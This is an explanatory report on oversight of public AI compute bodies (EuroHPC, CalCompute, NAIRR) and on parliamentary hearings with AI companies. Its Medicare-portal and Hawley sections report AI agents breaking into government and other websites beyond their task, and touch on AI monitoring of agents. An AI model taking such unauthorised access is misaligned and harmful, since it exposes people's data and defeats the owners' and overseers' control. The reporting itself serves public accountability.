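When the auditors followed up eight observations from earlier audits, EuroHPC had settled three of them. It had updated and tested its plans for keeping the organisation running after a disaster, adopted a policy on sensitive jobs and introduced a scoring grid for job applicants.

The other five remained open. One was about EuroHPC's unspent cash, which had grown from €840.7 million to €904.7 million during 2024. Recruitment had improved too slowly, which probably made other problems worse, since EuroHPC was supposed to manage about €7 billion with a full staff of only 54.

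EuroHPC could not correct the shortfall in private contributions on its own, because the founding regulation sets both the target and the kinds of contribution that count, and only the Council can amend it. The auditors had raised the matter every year since 2021. In January 2026 the Council amended the regulation but left both rules unchanged.

Gigafactories would bring in far more private money by another route, which may satisfy the Parliament's wish for investment. But this arrangement would put most of the new computing time outside EuroHPC's access rules.

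### Why discharge comes too late to change an allocation

In December 2024 EuroHPC committed about €765 million to its first seven AI factories, moving resources from other planned investments and cancelling or postponing several of them. Some users would therefore gain computing power at the expense of others. The auditors' report treated this decision mainly as a reason for low budget use. The Parliament did not finish its review until sixteen months after EuroHPC chose the hosts.

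The Parliament knew about the shift towards AI. In April 2024 it had voted by 525 to 32, with 21 abstentions, for the amendment that opened EuroHPC to AI start-ups, Agence Europe reported. The vote did not settle which other projects would have to wait.

The audit also does not test whether the right people got computing time. The auditors examined a sample of five payments in detail and found, for example, that one project had calculated staff costs incorrectly. Such checks can uncover waste and fraud, but none of the auditors' observations on EuroHPC concerned how it chose users. EuroHPC could give all its computing time to one deserving project and still receive a clean opinion if it kept perfect accounts.

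The Parliament can postpone or refuse discharge, but a refusal carries no automatic penalty. The clearest example is the Council, which the Parliament has refused discharge for years, most recently "because of its refusal to cooperate with MEPs", according to a press release quoted by Agence Europe. The Council still spends its budget and writes EuroHPC's founding regulation.

A smaller body might take a refusal more seriously. EuroHPC's director has to appear before the committee in person, and the same auditors return a year later to check what has changed. This pressure, an informal consequence in Bovens's terms, seems to work best on matters the director controls.

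### The Parliament's opinion on the founding regulation

For most EU laws, the Parliament and the Council must agree on a text. For the EuroHPC regulation, the EU treaties require the Council only to ask for the Parliament's opinion, not to follow it.

The Parliament approved the original proposal for the 2021 regulation by 643 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to Parltrack. The Commission proposed the gigafactory amendment on 15 July 2025, and ministers were due to settle their general approach on 8 or 9 December, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The Parliament supported the amendment by 604 votes to 37, with 18 abstentions, but asked for changes.

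One of these changes would have defined a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*. The Council's final definition contains no number. The Council may have had a good reason to leave it out, since a fixed threshold would soon be out of date and might exclude smaller countries. But a threshold also affects which projects can get public money, and the Parliament could not insist on including one.

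The European Parliament has broadly agreed with each expansion of EuroHPC, voting in favour by large majorities, so it is hard to know how the Council would treat a serious objection from Parliament.

### How far public control reaches into a gigafactory

Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the countries that helped to pay for it. The consortium needs this body's approval before it can do any of three things:

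- make an access agreement with an entity from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's interests or security
- make a substantial change to the facility's ownership, control or finances that affects the EU or the countries involved
- significantly change the facility's strategic purpose

These are real vetoes, and the public funders would hold them even if they had paid only a third of the capital cost. The vetoes mainly protect Europe from losing control of the facility. They would not normally let the public body decide which European companies may use the consortium's time, or let it stop an ordinary training run because the model seemed dangerous. The EU's AI Act could still apply to that model, but other authorities enforce it.

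Gigafactories also have narrower reporting duties than EuroHPC's supercomputers. A centre that hosts a supercomputer must send the Governing Board a yearly audit report and data on how people used the machine. A gigafactory's host must also send an audit report, but its usage data need to cover only the EU's share of the time. In the €4 billion example, the board could learn in detail who used the EU's 17% but little about how the consortium used its 66%.

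The Parliament would see even less, because these reports go to the Governing Board and the Parliament's discharge procedure covers EuroHPC's budget rather than the consortium's. EuroHPC's contracts must let the Court of Auditors and the EU's anti-fraud investigators carry out checks, so they can still follow public money after a consortium receives it. But an auditor tracing the EU's €680 million has no general mandate to judge how companies use computing time they paid for themselves.

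A fair argument for this arrangement is that companies would be reluctant to invest €2.6 billion in a machine if politicians could decide who used it, and without their money there might be no gigafactory and no public share. This is a weaker argument against reporting, because a consortium could publish the broad categories of its users, or report its largest training runs confidentially, without giving the Parliament any power to choose among them.

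### What the Parliament can change

Suppose the hospital chain in the invented example is a public one in Portugal. Instead of waiting for Company A's next model, it decides to train its own, and EuroHPC turns down its application for computing time.

| Question | Governments on the board | European Parliament | The hospital chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information? | They can, including yearly data on use | It can, through the accounts and audits | It can request documents, with exceptions |
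| Who can demand answers? | They can, from the director | It can, at a yearly hearing | It can complain to the European Ombudsman |
| What can they block or change? | Sites and access rules, together with the Commission | The EU budget, together with the Council | Nothing |
| Whom can they remove? | The director, if the Commission proposes it | Nobody at EuroHPC | Nobody |
| Who chose them? | Each government chose its representative | EU voters | It represents itself |

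The Ombudsman could investigate whether EuroHPC had treated the application properly, but could not order it to provide the computing time. A sympathetic member of the Parliament could raise the case at the next hearing, perhaps months after the hospitals needed the machine. If the patients' charity objected to Company C training its model on the consortium's share of a gigafactory, the Ombudsman and the member would be able to do even less.

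The Parliament does have influence before EuroHPC spends its money. It and the Council agree the EU's annual budget and pass the laws behind programmes such as Digital Europe and Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Those laws affect who gets computing time, because companies doing research with Horizon Europe money can use EuroHPC's machines free of charge. The Parliament could try to shift funding towards medical AI, much as Congress set aside part of Sematech's grant for environmental work, but it would need the Council's agreement. Cutting EuroHPC's budget would be a poor way to help the hospitals, because it would leave less computing time for everyone.

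The European Parliament can also put pressure on the Commission, which has half of the votes on EuroHPC's board. Its members can question commissioners at any time of year. A two-thirds majority can force the whole Commission to resign, but the Parliament would not use that power over a rejected application for computing time.

The Parliament can therefore influence which broad groups receive computing power, but only slowly and with the agreement of governments. It has no say over individual allocations, which is probably good, because politicians would be tempted to favour projects in their own constituencies. The more important gap is that the Governing Board can adopt the access rules, which determine how much time goes to start-ups, hospitals or defence, without asking the Parliament.

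The Council could close that gap by requiring EuroHPC's board to present new access rules to a parliamentary committee before adopting them and to answer the committee's objections in writing. The committee could include national members of parliament, as the one that scrutinises Europol does, because national governments control much of the computing time that EuroHPC doesn't. Members of the European Parliament would not need a vote on the board, although California lets legislative leaders appoint some members of the body planning its public computing cluster.

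## Public compute bodies in the United States, CalCompute and NAIRR

EuroHPC reserves no seats for patients, workers or consumers, but California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, reserves some on the body that will plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. When he signed the law on 29 September 2025, the Governor of California (2025) said that CalCompute would advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The federal government already shares computing power through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which reserves no seats for these groups.

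### Who plans CalCompute

SB 53 creates a consortium of 14 members inside California's Government Operations Agency. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute lists four kinds of member:

| Members | Seats | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, other academic research institutions and national laboratories | 4 | Secretary of Government Operations |
| Experts in technology and AI | 4 | Secretary of Government Operations |
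| Unions whose members AI affects | 3 | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Public-interest groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates | 3 | Senate Rules Committee |

The secretary belongs to the governor's administration, so the executive branch picks eight members and the legislature picks six. An earlier draft of the bill had the same split, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

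The six legislative appointees come closer to being outside representatives than FINRA's public governors do. A union official, for example, has members who can complain to her. But the Speaker chooses which unions take part and may leave out one he dislikes. The patients' charity from the invented example could plausibly get a public-interest seat. The hospital chain fits none of the categories unless a university runs it.

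Members are reimbursed for expenses but not paid. That is easier for a professor to accept than for a small charity, which would have to spare one of its few employees. The statute has no voting rule. If the consortium decided by majority, the secretary's eight appointees could outvote the other six.

### Planning the cluster without running it

The consortium's only product is a report, due to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The consortium must estimate what CalCompute would cost, suggest how to fund it, and recommend who should govern it and how to decide which users and projects get computing time. The consortium dissolves once the agency submits the report.

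The union and public-interest members would therefore influence CalCompute's design but have no power over how it is run. The charity could persuade the consortium to recommend reserving a tenth of the computing time for research on patient safety, but the legislature could ignore that recommendation. If the legislature accepted it and CalCompute's managers later gave the time to someone else, the charity would no longer have a seat from which to object.

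There is a reasonable case for dissolving a planning body, since people who design an institution may be tempted to give themselves permanent jobs in it. But the statute could still have guaranteed unions and public-interest groups seats on whatever board replaced the consortium. CalCompute's outsiders, unlike ICANN's community, would have no guaranteed powers and would depend on the legislature to act on their advice.

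The University of California may end up with the most influence. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the university, whose own governing board would then probably make the final decisions. The university could also accept private donations towards the cluster. The consortium's report has to describe any proposed partnership with a technology company in detail, so the outside members would at least see such deals at the planning stage.

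### A consortium without an appropriation

None of this takes effect until the legislature appropriates money for it. In spring 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster and was nominating candidates for the consortium, was still waiting for the appropriation, the appointments and the report. It is unclear whether the legislature has provided the money since. Even if the consortium had received it that summer, it would have had only about six months before the January deadline. That deadline also depends on the appropriation, because it is in the same section of the law.

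CalCompute shows that a legislature will write seats for workers and the public into law, but it doesn't yet show how those members behave or whether anyone listens to them. The Economic Security Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, supported CalCompute as a way to open up infrastructure that a handful of giant companies would otherwise control. CalCompute has not yet been funded, so those companies still control that infrastructure.

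### How NAIRR shares out computing power

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American university research, launched a pilot of NAIRR in January 2024. Fourteen other agencies and 28 private partners joined it, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but that NSF is now making NAIRR permanent.

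Among the private partners, Microsoft and IBM provide cloud computing, Cerebras provides specialised training hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to their models. Hugging Face and others contribute software and tools. The federal resources are mostly supercomputers at universities and national laboratories.

Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe how researchers apply:

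1. A researcher at an eligible American organisation submits a proposal of up to three pages, at any time of year.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, usually in a monthly round.
3. A committee matches the selected proposals to machines or services. Every provider has a representative on this committee, which can change the amount or type of resource.
4. Successful applicants hear within three months.
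5. They get access one to three weeks later and normally have 12 months to use it.
6. They report on their progress, and must make the results openly available.

Reviewers consider whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, is feasible and ready to start, has a team with the right experience, and needs the computing power it requests. None of the criteria directly concerns who would benefit.

NAIRR's focus areas have changed. A 2024 version of the call, in Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, included separate areas for AI safety, cancer treatment, farming and the environment. By January 2026 the list was mostly about AI methods, automation, open-source tools and training, though it still mentioned security and trust. Medical projects can still qualify, and one of NAIRR's examples is training AI to detect disease in medical images. But such changes can move computing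 power from one group of researchers to another, and nobody represents patients when they happen.

### One request, from application to refusal

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) uses an anonymised request to illustrate common reasons for rejection. The team asked for 18,000 node-hours on a supercomputer in Texas. Each node has four Nvidia A100 chips, so this came to 72,000 chip-hours. The earlier experiments it cited to support its estimate add up to at most about 5,600 chip-hours. The team may have meant to repeat them many times, but it didn't explain that. It also asked for 40 terabytes of storage, although the datasets it listed came to about 10.

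If the reviewers refuse the team's request because its figures don't make sense, the published process includes no appeal. NSF lets applicants for ordinary grants ask it to reconsider a refusal, but it is unclear whether this extends to NAIRR's computing time. The team can get advice at monthly office hours and submit a new proposal at any time. It can also request a small start-up allocation, which NAIRR decides on within two weeks, and use it to run a test and include the measurements in a new proposal.

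That is probably more useful to this team than an appeal, because the reviewers were right. It would help less if a team thought the reviewers had misunderstood its field, or suspected a company on the matching committee of giving it less than it needed.

The public has even less information. NAIRR publishes the lead researcher's name, a summary and the resources awarded for each successful project, but this list leaves out rejected applications. If reviewers kept turning down research on patient safety, the charity would have no easy way to find out, and even if it did, it could not contest a decision about someone else's project.

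The number of awards is also weak evidence of what people do with them. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI, including NAIRR, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda used AI models to classify the terms in two passes, which often disagreed on questions that needed interpretation but agreed on the count of seven.

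### The 2023 plan and what exists now

Congress set up a task force to study whether the country needed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and how to build one. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) concluded that access to computing power and data had become concentrated in large companies, rich universities and national laboratories. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) describes the governance the task force proposed. The task force estimated that the resource would cost about $2.6 billion over six years, according to the Potomac Officers Club.

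| | Task force's proposal, 2023 | Arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal direction | NSF, with a steering committee of agencies | Much the same |
| Daily operations | A separate operating entity | A new operations centre |
| Outside advice | Science, technology and ethics boards | An advisory board, if NSF decides to create one |
| Users | A user committee | A user forum that elects its own chair and board |
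| Donors | Not a separate governing body | A forum that private partners organise themselves |

NSF announced the operations centre on 1 September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and NSF will pay up to $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre will coordinate providers, run a website for applications and support users. Its award doesn't pay for the machines on which researchers run their projects, so it isn't directly comparable with the $2.6 billion figure.

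The most important loss is the ethics board, whose members might have asked what a project was for as well as whether its budget made sense. The user forum can give feedback but has no vote. It will be independent of the operations centre, which is an improvement on advisers whom a body picks for itself. But it represents researchers who already have access, so it is more likely to ask for shorter queues than to question whether NAIRR should support a particular kind of research.

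As of June 2025, Congress had not given this structure a firm legal basis. NAIRR was still not "fully authorized or appropriated", according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025), and it is unclear whether Congress has changed that since. The CREATE AI Act of 2023 (text in Emerging Technology Observatory, *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, 2023) would have written NAIRR into law and required periodic independent assessments, but it did not pass. Because NSF has built NAIRR largely out of its existing programmes, it can redesign the user forum, or decide against an advisory board, without asking Congress to amend a law.

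### Do the donors have too much influence?

Congress could set conditions for Sematech's members, but at NAIRR the companies are the contributors, so they have more say over the terms and can decide what to offer and for how long. By September 2025 Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud were listed as "on pause", and they still were in January. This may simply mean that researchers had claimed everything on offer, since Argonne's call warned that resources might disappear when that happened. Either way, researchers who had planned to use those services had to look elsewhere.

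Donors also take part in matching. Suppose a team wants to test whether OpenAI's models give dangerous medical advice, and asks NAIRR for access to them. OpenAI, as a provider, has a representative on the committee that decides how much access the team gets. Peer reviewers have already approved the project by then, which limits what any company can do, and there is no evidence that a donor has blocked a critic. But a cautious researcher might still choose a question less awkward for the company. NAIRR partly recognises this problem and lets applicants who want only government-funded resources ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners, but the team in this example can't use that option because it needs OpenAI's models.

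Under a newer scheme called Deep Partnerships, some companies work closely with selected projects. The project areas and expectations vary by company. This could give researchers help they would not get from a supercomputer centre, but it could also draw them towards questions that interest the company.

Public providers have interests too. The San Diego and Texas centres, which will run NAIRR's operations, supply some of its machines, and the head of the Texas centre sat on the 2023 task force alongside a Google Cloud executive. NSF has guarded against the most obvious conflict of interest by not funding the operations centre to run competitions that choose which resources to pay for. But the centre must propose within a year how it would handle allocations, so it could eventually manage a process that sends users to machines supplied by San Diego and Texas.

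Defenders of the donors reply that NAIRR would be much smaller without them. The total value of the donations is hard to estimate because they include cloud credits, software and access to models. The federal machines in the January catalogue, some of which also serve other programmes, include about 1,360 of Nvidia's H100 or related Grace Hopper chips. That number of chips is less than 2% of the number of processors that the European Parliament wanted in one gigafactory, so NAIRR has little computing power to spare.

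NAIRR still kept growing while donations from three of its best-known donors were paused. It had served over 400 teams and educators in its first 18 months, and about 900 after two and a half years. These totals suggest that NAIRR could survive the loss of a few cloud companies, but they don't show how much computing power each team received, so they can't prove that the missing donations didn't matter.

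The defenders' reply is stronger for AI models. Michael and Middelkoop praise a request for about $16,000 worth of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which a team wanted for a public data service with around a million users a month. A federal supercomputer could run an open model, but not GPT-4o. NSF could buy access to such models instead of accepting it as a gift, and $16,000 is not much money. Buying access for hundreds of teams would cost more, but the companies would then have less reason to sit on the matching committee.

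### The five questions applied to both bodies

| Question | CalCompute's union and public-interest members | NAIRR's users and the wider public |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information? | Nobody has a specified right, but members would help write the report | Anyone can see the list of awards and request federal records, with exceptions |
| Who can demand answers? | The legislature, which receives the report | NSF and Congress; users can give feedback |
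| What can they block or change? | They can shape recommendations | Nothing directly |
| Whom can they remove? | Nobody | Users can replace their forum's board at elections |
| Who chose them? | Leaders of the legislature | Users will elect the forum's board; the public has no representative |

NAIRR has the better answer to the first question, partly because it exists and CalCompute does not, while California has the better answer to the last. Both could improve without new institutions. California's legislature could fund CalCompute only if it gives permanent voting seats to the kinds of people the legislature chose as planners. Those members could vote on the access rules but not on individual applications.

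NSF's best opportunity will come when the operations centre submits its allocation plan, probably around September 2027. NSF could require the plan to include a second review for applicants who can point to a specific error, and yearly figures on refusals by field. It could also keep a company off the matching committee when a project tests that company's models.

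## Parliamentary committees questioning technology and AI companies

Congress pays for much of NAIRR, so a congressional committee that dislikes how NSF runs it can threaten its budget. Members would fund the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but a committee could still call them in to explain a decision. Committees in Australia and the United States questioned individual AI companies in this way in the autumn of 2026.

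### What a committee can demand

Parliaments give their committees different powers, but most democracies have some version of these:

| Power | What outsiders gain | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Summon people | Somebody has to answer questions | A person abroad can ignore the summons |
| Demand documents | Evidence that the company did not select | The committee can rarely enforce a demand for files held abroad |
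| Hear evidence in public or in private | Publicity, or details that are unsafe to publish | A witness who does not come gives neither |
| Publish findings | A judgement that voters and journalists can use | Nobody has to act on it |
| Propose laws | Binding duties, if parliament agrees | The duties mostly reach companies that do business in the country |
| Control public money | A budget cut, or a condition on a grant | It does nothing to a body without public money |

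The penalties for refusing to cooperate are weaker than they sound, even within a legislature's own country. Australia's parliament can jail a person for up to six months but can fine a company no more than A$25,000. Britain's House of Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. When Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a Commons committee, the House formally admonished him in April 2019, and that July he became the prime minister's chief adviser. In the United States, defying a congressional subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

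Committees also protect people who want to talk. In Britain and Australia, nobody can sue a witness over what she tells a committee. In the invented example, if Company C's evaluator lived in either country, a committee could order her to give evidence, and C could not enforce a confidentiality clause against her for doing so.

### Facebook in London and Ottawa

In 2018 a House of Commons committee chaired by Damian Collins was investigating disinformation and Facebook's handling of personal data. It had no power to compel Mark Zuckerberg, who lives in California, to appear, and he turned down its invitations. Collins then invited members of eight other parliaments, including Argentina's and Singapore's, to question Facebook alongside his committee. They called themselves the International Grand Committee and hoped that Zuckerberg would find it harder to refuse nine parliaments.

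Zuckerberg still refused to attend the hearing on 27 November, so the members set out an empty chair with his name plate and questioned Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president who also sat in the House of Lords. Zuckerberg had testified to the US Congress in April and met the leaders of the European Parliament in Brussels in May. The Brussels format suited him because he heard all the questions first and then chose which to answer in the time left.

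Collins had more success with documents, through unusual luck. His committee had no power over Facebook's headquarters, and it got internal Facebook emails only because the founder of Six4Three, an American app company that was suing Facebook, brought them into its jurisdiction on a visit to London that November. A Californian court had sealed the emails. Collins sent a parliamentary officer to the founder's hotel, and the founder handed them over after officials warned him that he could face a fine or prison. The committee published about 250 pages in December. In one email Zuckerberg approved a plan to cut off Vine, a rival video app, from Facebook users' lists of friends.

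A larger group met in Ottawa in May 2019. Canada's ethics committee had summoned Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, but Facebook sent two policy officials instead. The committee voted to summon both executives again if they ever entered Canada, but that parliament ended with an election in the autumn.

Members at both meetings signed non-binding statements of principle about regulating the internet. Collins's committee also recommended a compulsory code of conduct with an independent regulator. Britain passed a law along roughly those lines, the Online Safety Act, in October 2023, almost five years after the hearing. Many other people had campaigned for it, so the hearing deserves only part of the credit.

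### The Medicare portal hearing

Both houses of Australia's parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). By then, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, but the Australian government did not know.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from government emails and text messages:

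- On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.
- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
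- The agency's staff found the email the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. Days later, the head of the inquiry said the committee had called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Neither would attend, although Anthropic asked for another date, according to Stan's *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). A formal summons would probably not have changed their minds, because the maximum fine for ignoring it was less than OpenAI was spending every hour to review its agents' past behaviour, at about A$717,000 a day.

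OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where he began with an apology. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said the company had held back because it wanted to understand the facts before speaking to the people affected, and he now thought that was a mistake. He agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. The company confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

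Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI would now notify people before it fully understood an incident, and that it was checking tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An alarm now goes off during training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. He credited this monitoring with letting OpenAI tell New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support compulsory reporting of such incidents.

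### What the hearing left out

Kwon promised written answers to the technical questions. He said OpenAI had found no other incidents involving Australian websites, but the company was searching about 50 petabytes of its own data with the help of its own AI models, and the committee had no way to repeat the search. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had looked for similar breaches and found none, but the committee could not verify this either.

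Committee members usually can't test an answer while the witness is still in the room, as one minor exchange shows. Aaron Violi, a Liberal MP, asked whether OpenAI's staff had used AI to write the email to Services Australia. Kwon didn't think so but offered to check. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports that, days later, Guardian Australia cited unnamed sources as saying that AI had produced some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final text. The same report adds that Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, weeks after OpenAI learned of the breach, and that the breach did not come up.

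Parliament got much of its best evidence from its own government. On 23 November the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts after Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, asked for them. They showed that news of the breach spread slowly inside the government and that officials had worried OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. OpenAI's witness could hardly have given the committee this information. A parliament has far more power over ministers than over a foreign company, so asking the government what the company told it can work better than questioning the company.

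In The Point's *AI Select Committee*, Darcie Newland, a policy officer at the Working with Women Alliance, complained that the committee's members had let the companies advertise and had not asked about harms AI already does, such as sexualised fake images and discrimination in hiring. The first complaint has some basis, since Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, invited Kwon to spend 60 seconds persuading Australian parents and workers of AI's benefits. But the committee also heard from arts and media organisations that week. Outsiders can give evidence to a committee, but its members decide what to ask the companies.

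### From the hearing to a proposed law

Six days after the hearing, the committee sent Albanese its early advice. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to show new models to security agencies early, as a condition of training them in Australia. Although a committee cannot force Altman to fly in for a hearing, it can recommend conditions his company must meet to build a data centre in the country.

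The government responded on 10 November with its plan for compulsory safety standards and a regulator, and said the plan matched the committee's early advice. The committee's effect is hard to judge because ministers were considering compulsory incident reporting before the letter arrived, and Senator David Pocock said the prime minister's office had marked up a draft of it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that a senior adviser suggested changes and wrote "fine" beside some passages. The committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and her Liberal co-chair, Jonno Duniam, insisted it was working independently. If Pocock is right, the government had some influence over advice that it then cited to support its own plan.

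One of the final report's 46 recommendations is for a standing parliamentary committee on AI, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, from an earlier committee, proposed a permanent joint committee to oversee how public bodies adopt AI before the Medicare breach happened. A standing committee can recall witnesses to ask what they have done about their promises, which a temporary committee can't do once it has reported.

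Two of the recommendations deal with the limits of Australian power. Laboratories that train models abroad could meet the evaluation requirement through an international network of government AI safety institutes, so Australia would not need its own inspectors overseas. Companies would also have to report suspected unauthorised activity. Regulators could not penalise them on the basis of those reports, but could still do so on the basis of their own investigations. In Bovens's terms, the committee would give up some power to impose consequences in order to get more information. That seems a reasonable trade, because by Kwon's own account the Australians might never have found the breach.

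### Washington and Westminster

American committees are better placed to question AI companies because most frontier developers and their executives are in the United States, but they don't always use this advantage. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, as Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is unclear what OpenAI replied.

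The subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on rogue agents the day before that deadline. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that companies often rely on AI to monitor their agents because people can't follow so much activity in detail. He asked for more public reporting of incidents. Hawley wanted developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House accord, which Trump had called morally binding, because a company could stop feeling bound by it. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

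Congress pressed Nvidia much harder in December over how its restricted chips had reached China. Members of two House committees privately questioned chief executive Jensen Huang on 1 December and general counsel Tim Teter the next day. They said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang. According to WBJB's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks said Teter had told them that an executive at a customer under investigation for smuggling had asked Huang for a job. Meeks said Huang had not mentioned the request. Huang said he had not known of concerns that the customer might be evading export controls.

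On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent more than three hours before the Senate Banking Committee. Senator Jim Banks held up a letter that he and Elizabeth Warren had sent Huang a year earlier about the same national security risks, so a written warning had not been enough. Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling* reports that the senators also approved, without audible objection, a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he did not appear as scheduled on 17 December.

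A committee could question the members of an AI consortium in the same way. In the invented example, it could question the directors from A, B and C separately about the exemption and compare their accounts of who had argued for what. That would help with Bovens's problem of many hands, provided the committee was able to question all three.

The most prominent AI witness in Britain in late 2026 was the prime minister rather than a company. Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that he wanted to draw a line and keep humans in control, WSOC-TV reported. Members can hold him to that because his government needs the Commons' confidence.

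British committees have also divided the subject between them. *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, a transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is dated 2025 but records a hearing held in January 2026. The chair listed five other committees whose inquiries touched on AI, on subjects ranging from online misogyny to financial services. The witnesses that day came from a British start-up with £1 million in funding, a consultancy and LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI. They all agreed that developers of the largest models should have specific duties to protect human rights, but none represented a company for which such duties would be costly.

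### The scrutiny group for Europol

The International Grand Committee could not require anyone to attend, but the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group can require one agency, Europol, to appear before it. Europol helps the police forces of EU countries share intelligence. Its founding regulation created the group, which first met in 2017. Each national parliament can send up to four members and the European Parliament up to 16, so well over 100 people can take part. The group meets twice a year, once in Brussels and once in the country that holds the EU's rotating presidency.

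The regulation gives the group several rights:

- Europol's executive director and the chair of its management board must appear when the group asks them to.
- The EU's data protection supervisor must appear at least once a year.
- Europol must send the group its annual activity report, threat assessments and other documents, and consult it on plans for future years. The group can ask for more documents, subject to secrecy rules.
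- Since 2022, two members of the group can attend two management board meetings a year, without a vote.

Members can also send written questions and publish conclusions. They can't block a decision, cut Europol's budget or dismiss its director, although the European Parliament has some power over the agency's money through the annual budget and discharge procedures.

The group also has practical weaknesses. Two short meetings a year leave each member very little time to speak, and many members are replaced after national elections. The European Parliament and whichever national parliament is hosting share the secretarial work, so few staff follow Europol for the group all year. Members also cannot normally examine individual operations.

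Europol had collected huge amounts of data from national police forces, including data about people with no established link to a crime. The scrutiny group could question Europol's director about this, but the data protection supervisor and then the legislature decided what happened to the data. In January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol to delete data about such people once it was more than six months old. Later that year the European Parliament and the Council changed the regulation to let Europol keep much of what it already held.

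The NATO Parliamentary Assembly has even fewer rights. It brings together about 280 legislators from the member countries, with larger countries sending more. NATO's founding treaty does not mention it, and it has no right to summon anyone or see classified plans. The secretary general still comes and answers questions, because NATO needs national parliaments to approve defence budgets and ratify new members. The Assembly has its own permanent staff, and the Europol group would benefit from having the same.

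An AI consortium funded by companies would not depend on parliaments in this way, so its leaders might not appear before an assembly without formal rights, as happened with the Grand Committee. The Europol model suits such a consortium better because Europol's own rules require its director to attend.

### Open and closed hearings

Some information a committee would want about frontier AI is dangerous to publish. For example, an open discussion of the weakness in Services Australia's portal could have helped other attackers before the agency repaired it.

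Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee shows what legislators can do in private. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both Houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. The Official Secrets Act binds them, and they hear most of their evidence in closed sessions. In 2018 the committee reported on how British intelligence had dealt with allies who mistreated detainees after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had studied about 40,000 documents and counted 232 cases in which British personnel gave an ally questions or intelligence after they knew or suspected mistreatment. The committee would have been very unlikely to arrive at that number through an open hearing.

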